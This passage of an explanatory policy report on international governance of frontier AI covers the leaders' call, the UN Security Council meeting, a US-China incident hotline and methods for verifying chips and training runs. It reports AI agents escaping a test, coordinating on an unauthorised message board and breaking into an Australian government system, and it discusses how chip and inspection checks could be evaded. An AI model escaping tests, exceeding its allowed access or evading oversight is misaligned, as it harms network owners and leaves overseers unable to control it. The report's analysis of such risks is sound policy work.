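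If Congress replaced the state laws with similar national duties, companies would save some paperwork and the public would lose little protection. If Congress only removed the state laws, companies would go back to voluntary promises in the country with the most leading developers. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois complained that Congress and the president had not acted when he signed his state's law in July 2026, the Daily Herald reported. A federal law would also matter to other countries, because the US Constitution does not let states make treaties. California can require OpenAI to report an incident to the state, but only the federal government can promise to pass that report to another government.

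## What binding international rules are proposed, and who opposes them?

No treaty obliges a government to warn other countries about a dangerous frontier model. In the second half of 2026, political leaders, scientists and the heads of AI companies proposed several ways to fill this gap, ranging from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to giving governments the means to slow AI development everywhere. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, rejects any international regulator.

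### The leaders' call

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement with 22 signatories, including themselves. The signatories come from 20 countries and the European Commission, and include the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. They cited AI systems' recent break-ins as a reason to act. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains three demands:

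1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment, and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
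3. UN member states should build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The first demand, mandatory testing before deployment, needs a law because a company can promise to test its own models but cannot require its rivals to test theirs. Testing at that stage would also come too late to prevent break-ins during internal tests.

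The proposed institution is the most original part of the call. Suppose it had adopted a threshold of 20 percentage points of uplift in biology, and a national institute found that Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, had reached 22. The institution could then call a meeting, but the leaders' wording gives it no power to stop the release, and the governments at the meeting would still have to agree on a response.

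A trigger like this suits the evidence dilemma fairly well, because governments could agree now on which results would alarm them and decide how to respond once they know more about the model. But they could easily meet too late. By then, Heron's developer might have been using the model internally for months, or a developer elsewhere might have published the weights of a similar model.

The call creates no agency, names no technical thresholds and sets up no mandatory testing regime, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The ministers who met in Seoul in 2024 had wanted to propose thresholds within nine months but never agreed on any. In *Statement*, the Future of Life Institute's response, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions.

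None of the UN Security Council's five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) was among the signatories. Some signatories have AI developers, such as Cohere in Canada and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, but not the developers of the most advanced models. Those developers do have customers in the signatory countries, whose governments could require tests before a company sells its models there, as the EU already does.

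The absence of Britain and France is only weak evidence that they oppose the aims. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said two days later that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and that Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency next year (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, joined a follow-up video meeting that Finland and Norway organised on 30 October (Sada El-Balad, *وزير الخارجية الفرنسي*). On 9 November the French presidency published its own declaration, *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificiel* (Élysée, 2026), which opens by affirming a shared interest in making advanced AI safe, secure and useful.

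### France takes the question to the Security Council

France held the Security Council's rotating presidency in September and used it to call a meeting on the 23rd. The Council had discussed AI before, in 2023 and 2024, but this was its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. ABC Color's *El Consejo de Seguridad debatirá hoy las amenazas de la IA* (2026) lists the four questions on the agenda:

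- What risks does rapid progress in AI pose to world peace?
- How should governments and others respond?
- Which diplomatic and confidence-building measures could contain the threats?
- How can anyone evaluate and verify models as fast as developers improve them?

Barrot says in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) that the summer's break-ins prompted the meeting. Barrot adds that it would be naive to think governments had heard about every incident.

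The Council deals with threats to international peace, so France had to show that AI was one. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI makes dual-use expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. The evidence for this is strong in hacking, and in biology it is stronger for trained people than for novices.

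The UN Security Council has acted against the spread of dangerous expertise before. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 required every country to have laws against terrorists and other non-state actors obtaining nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The resolution bound all UN members without each having to sign a treaty. A similar resolution could oblige every country to make its developers test frontier models, but it would need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member.

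### What the experts and executives proposed

The four outsiders France invited to brief the Council wanted rules of quite different strengths. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to assess frontier models and check each other's commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system to notify other countries of serious incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

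States could easily agree to the ban because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids them to develop such weapons by any means, but for the same reason it would add little unless it also required governments to make developers block that use. The tests and notifications would change more. If they had existed in June, an agreed contact might have told Australia about the Medicare intrusion within days of its discovery.

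Sam Altman of OpenAI likewise asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, quick reporting of incidents, and secure channels for warning the operators of critical infrastructure. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, went further and called for licences for frontier AI. Licensing would require a developer to get permission to proceed, whereas the American state laws only require it to publish its plans and report what goes wrong. Bengio also wanted countries to agree on what counts as an AI incident, which consistent reporting requires.

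Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, was more worried about powerful AI remaining in a few hands. He suggested requiring companies to share complete records of what their agents did during an incident, so that other defenders could learn from them. According to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, he also told the Council that his company had used a Chinese model to fight off OpenAI's agents because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones. This complicates the case for strict common safeguards, since rules that made every model refuse questions about hacking could have left Hugging Face without that help unless they exempted defenders.

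### The American and Chinese replies

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, responded for the United States, telling the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He said international bodies should share good practice and help countries build their own expertise, but dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that he argued Americans' elected representatives will regulate for Americans, and other countries should do the same for their own people.

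The democratic part of this argument deserves serious consideration because voters can remove politicians who pass a national law they dislike, but have no such power over an international agency. Such an agency might also hold back American companies for reasons unrelated to safety if governments hostile to the United States had a vote in it. Few international organisations could hire enough people who understand frontier models, and even the EU has struggled to do so.

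But frontier models affect people outside the country that regulates them. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, for example, and Australians cannot vote for the American politicians who set OpenAI's rules. Altman drew the opposite conclusion from the same democratic principle, telling the Council that decisions this important could not belong to "labs in San Francisco alone".

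China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. According to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, he also accused "certain major Powers" of trying to keep their technological lead through monopoly. He argued that rival technology blocs would produce incompatible standards and endanger everyone's security, and invited other countries to join China's initiative on AI governance.

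China is therefore much more supportive of global governance than the United States, but endorsing the idea is easier than letting inspectors into Chinese data centres. Chinese officials also see the danger as partly American. In an article published on 13 September, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and a hacking version of GPT-5.5 as new threats to China, according to Tiền Phong's *Hội đồng Bảo an Liên Hợp Quốc sắp họp về AI*. This gives Beijing a reason to want limits on American models, though not necessarily on Chinese ones.

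Russia's deputy ambassador argued that each state should decide how to keep AI under human control, and that international talks should be between governments and proceed by consensus (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). A consensus rule would let any one country block an agreement. The United States can already veto a binding resolution in the Security Council, so one has no chance unless the US position changes.

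### What the rest of the UN can do

The General Assembly has no veto, but its resolutions on such subjects do not bind anyone. In 2025 it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, to assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments to discuss it. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* describes the Dialogue's first gathering, in September 2025, as a chance for delegates to express their views. The day before, Kratsios had rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" at the Security Council, so the American position in 2026 was not new.

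The panel has been the more useful of the two so far. As this year's Assembly opened, it published a brief on how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. The brief found no assurance that people could reliably control such agents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*. A government without its own safety institute can use this work, but the panel cannot force a company to hand over a model for testing.

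Governments have become more interested in AI. In this year's UN general debate, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned it, up from five speeches four years earlier. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a shared framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. French President Emmanuel Macron argued that countries needed to be able to audit models themselves, and said France intended to take part in the race to build them, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

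The Security Council discussed new technology again on 24 November, in a debate on resolving conflicts that Latvia convened. India's ambassador called terrorists' possible misuse of AI "a matter of grave concern", according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). This is close to France's argument, although India hosted a summit whose declaration did not mention risk. The ambassador also warned against deepening inequality between countries.

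### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

Two days after rejecting global governance at the Security Council, the United States announced an AI agreement with China. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it consisted of a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, due to meet by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Before the Trump-Xi summit, officials had discussed notifying each other of incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

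The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese electricity company's computers, engineers in China would see an intrusion from American machines and might reasonably take it for a deliberate attack. In a prompt call, American officials could explain what had happened and help the engineers shut the agent out before anyone retaliated.

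Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. Qualifying incidents might or might not include an intrusion that did no damage, the theft of a model's weights, or a test showing that a new model could design a pathogen. CBS News reported that China's public statement on the summit was a page long and gave few details.

Earlier agreements of this kind were much more specific. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. In 1988 they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of each long-range ballistic missile launch, including the date, launch area and impact area.

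An AI version would be harder to write. Radar and satellites can detect a missile launch even if nobody reports it, but a government may not know that one of its companies' agents has broken into a foreign network. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare intrusion, and a hotline only helps once somebody knows there is something to report. A government could also use the channel to claim that a deliberate attack was an accident, and the other side would need the agent's records to tell the difference.

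The American desire for secrecy makes this worse. Trump has said he does not want to open up American AI work to China, but a useful warning may have to include details of what a model can do and how it escaped.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Ng described the meeting as friendly, but it left the dispute over American chip exports unresolved. That dispute matters for verifying an AI agreement, because most verification plans start with the chips.

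### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

Barrot told the Security Council that the world was in a position like the start of the atomic age and should regulate AI as it had regulated the atom. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts favour a deal similar to nuclear arms control, with verification and limits on both sides. These comparisons refer to two different systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert civilian material into bombs. Arms control treaties limit the arsenals of countries that already have nuclear weapons.

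The IAEA's checks, known as safeguards, work roughly like this:

1. A country declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it.
2. Inspectors examine the accounts, then measure and sample the material.
3. They leave seals and cameras so that they can tell whether anyone has moved it between visits.
4. If the agency's board finds that the country has broken its agreement, it reports the case to the Security Council.

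Even plutonium, which is relatively easy to measure, can't be accounted for exactly. If a plant processes 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1%, as much as 80 kg could be missing without the loss showing up in the accounts. The agency treats 8 kg as enough for one bomb, so 80 kg would be enough for ten. The seals and cameras are there partly because of this uncertainty.

| | Nuclear material | Frontier AI |
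|---|---|---|
| What can inspectors count? | Kilograms of plutonium and uranium | Chips, electricity and hours of computing |
| How much is dangerous? | 8 kg of plutonium, by the IAEA's standard | No agreed amount, and it falls as methods improve |
| Can they tell civilian from military use? | Often, from the level of enrichment | Rarely, because the same chips and models serve both |
| Can someone copy it? | No | Yes, once they have the weights |
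| Who controls it? | Mostly governments and licensed operators | Mostly private companies |
| What do countries get for accepting checks? | Help with civilian nuclear technology | No agreed benefit |

The comparison fails most seriously because model weights can be copied. Stolen plutonium is no longer a threat once police recover it, and 8 kg is enough for only one bomb, but a thief can make a thousand copies of a model's weights in a day, so recovering one copy achieves nothing. Counting chips might therefore help to control who can train a dangerous model, but it would do little about a model that has already leaked or that a developer has published.

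Applying the IAEA's bargain to AI would also put inspectors in the wrong places. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states and does not require them to open their weapons programmes to inspection. An AI agreement with the same exemption would send inspectors to countries such as Kenya but not to the United States and China, which lead frontier AI development.

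Treaties between nuclear rivals are a better comparison for an AI treaty. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. That was a big improvement on 1963, when talks about inspections failed. But its inspectors counted missiles and warheads that two governments owned. An AI treaty would have to cover computers that private companies use for thousands of customers, and open-weight developers in countries that had not signed.

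Nuclear safeguards have made cheating slower and riskier, which is a more realistic aim for AI than guaranteeing compliance. Iraq hid a weapons programme from the IAEA until after its defeat in 1991, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although many more could have built them, partly because of safeguards.

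### Checking chips, data centres and models

Advanced AI chips are the easiest part to count, because only a few factories make them. A register could give each chip a number, and chip owners would have to report any sale or move. Inspectors would then visit randomly chosen sites. If the register covered five million chips and was accurate to 2%, up to 100,000 chips could be missing, enough to pass the American states' compute threshold in about 29 days under the same assumptions as before. The register would therefore have to be very accurate, or inspectors would need other ways to find a large cluster.

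A trusted server could also check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. A chip smuggled to Shanghai, about 3,800 km from Singapore, could not reply to a server in Singapore in under 25 milliseconds. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to reply from another machine. It also doesn't show what the chip is doing, and covering chips made by Chinese companies would require China's cooperation.

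Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power and satellites can see their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. If each chip and its share of the cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. But a developer willing to wait could do the same amount of computing with 10,000 chips in about 290 days. The data centre would then draw only 14 megawatts and be much easier to pass off as an ordinary industrial site.

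Inspectors inside a data centre could learn more. Training a large model usually requires very fast connections between thousands of chips, while answering customers' questions requires fewer such connections. An agreement could limit them so that a site could keep serving customers but could train a frontier model only very slowly. The distinction between training and serving is becoming less reliable, because reinforcement learning consists largely of having a model attempt tasks, which looks much like serving customers from the outside.

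To check the training itself, a company could save the state of its model at regular intervals, along with the data it used. Inspectors would pick some of the intervals at random, repeat the calculations and see whether they got the same result. If a fraction *f* of the intervals are false and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false interval is approximately

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

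If 1% of the intervals were false, inspectors who checked 300 would have a 95% chance of catching the company. In a training run of 100,000 intervals, they would need to repeat 0.3% of the run. They could then take a digital fingerprint of the finished model and use it to confirm later that the company was using the version they had tested.

This would be an efficient way to check a declared training run, but it cannot reveal undeclared ones. To find those, governments would have to rely on the chip register, satellites, intelligence agencies and employees willing to report their employer. Repeating the calculations also requires access to the weights and data, which are a company's most valuable secrets. Inspectors might work inside a sealed facility and take out only a result such as "matches" or "does not match", but both sides would have to trust the machines inside.

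Better training methods would gradually weaken all of these checks. If computing needs fell to a third each year, as in the earlier example, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years. Inspectors would have to watch more and smaller sites each year, or accept that some abilities needed too few chips to control. An agreement that relied on counting chips could therefore work for several years, but it would not last as long as the nuclear treaties have.

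### From red lines to brakes

Some campaigners want governments to ban particular AI abilities or uses rather than control the overall pace of development. In September 2025, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state, called for international "red lines" by the end of 2026, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported. With less than a month left, governments look certain to miss that deadline. The leaders' call of September 2026 contains no red lines.

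In June 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation to make coordinated action possible, including "slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo. A week earlier, Anthropic had said that slowing global development would probably be good, if it were possible.

On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that automating AI research could make capabilities advance faster than people could understand or control. They argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. The published list had 1,171 signatories, including Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. Amodei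 signed soon afterwards, and the total reached 1,293, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*.

According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the letter does not call for a pause. The signatories wanted a working way to slow AI development, but left open the hardest question, whether and when anyone should use it. This let people who disagree about the danger sign the same text. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment, according to Gold (2026) in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

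The signatories left much unsettled, as comments from some of them show. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, wrote that pacing works only if it is international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

The US government could do much of what the letter asks without accepting a global regulator. It could pay for research on verification, test location checks on American chips, and invite foreign experts to try to defeat those checks. None of this would commit the government to slowing down, and it would help the government learn which parts of a future agreement were practical.

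Other researchers want a treaty that would stop the development of superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. They accept that the world would lose some benefits, that the United States would give up its lead, and that inspections might leak secrets or help authoritarian governments, but they think a race to build superintelligence would be worse. Their case depends on a high estimate of the danger, while the case for developing ways to slow or stop AI requires only a reasonable chance that governments will one day want to use them.

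### Amodei's plan and its critics

In September, Amodei asked companies to slow the pace of development. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers backed the idea but policymakers had mixed reactions. Bengio told the Security Council that "the race is not a law of nature" and that companies that say they would slow down if they could are free to do so. The short delays that OpenAI and Anthropic have already accepted partly support his view.

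Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, turns the idea into a proposal for a law on frontier developers. It has five parts:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- The government could block a risky training run.
- A company would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before letting a much stronger model help to build the next one.

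This rule would be binding but national. It would go well beyond the American state laws, which give no official the power to block training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The wait looks short, since at the recent pace of 14 to 19 points a year on Epoch AI's index, models gain only about two to five points in 60 to 90 days. But it would matter more if AI began to speed up its own development. Suppose one generation of models takes six months to build, the next three months and the one after that six weeks. All three would take ten and a half months without a wait, and nineteen and a half with a three-month wait for each. The first generation would take 50% longer and the third three times as long, so the rule would slow development most when it was fastest.

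The wait could help if evaluators used it to test the new model before it started to change its successor. But a company could keep developing the successor with its older models, and it would have a reason to argue that the new model was not "much stronger". Someone would have to define that phrase, which again raises the problem of measuring capability.

David Sacks repeated his charge of "regulatory capture" against the plan, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. As with audits, large companies can more easily afford resident evaluators, and a government that can block training might listen most to the companies it knows best. The wait, however, would mostly hold back the leading companies. A smaller company using models well behind the frontier would rarely have to stop, and could use the time to catch up.

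### Why neither government will slow down

The Trump administration objects to restraining AI at all, not just to the details of particular plans. On 14 September, Trump called the idea that AI threatens humanity a hoax, according to Tiền Phong. A week later, he told the General Assembly that the United States would "encourage it, not rein it in", and that whoever wins the AI race wins overall. Kratsios accepted that the technology was advancing quickly but told the Security Council that this was "not a reason to pause" it.

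The case against a slowdown is a serious one. A slower pace would delay new medicines and better defences against hacking, and until the verification methods have worked in practice, the United States could not be sure that China had slowed down too.

China has its own reason to distrust calls to slow frontier AI, because some of the Western executives making them, including Amodei, have also asked Washington to limit sales of advanced chips to China. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, responded that talk of threats and hostile competition only made it harder for countries to cooperate on managing AI. To Beijing, the two proposals together can easily look like a plan to keep China behind.

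Xi has been milder in public, saying at the White House in September that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. But a pause at today's level would leave American companies ahead, while a pause after China had caught up would leave the United States without the lead that Trump has promised to keep. Even if negotiators solved every technical problem of verification, they would still have to agree on which country would be ahead when the pause began.
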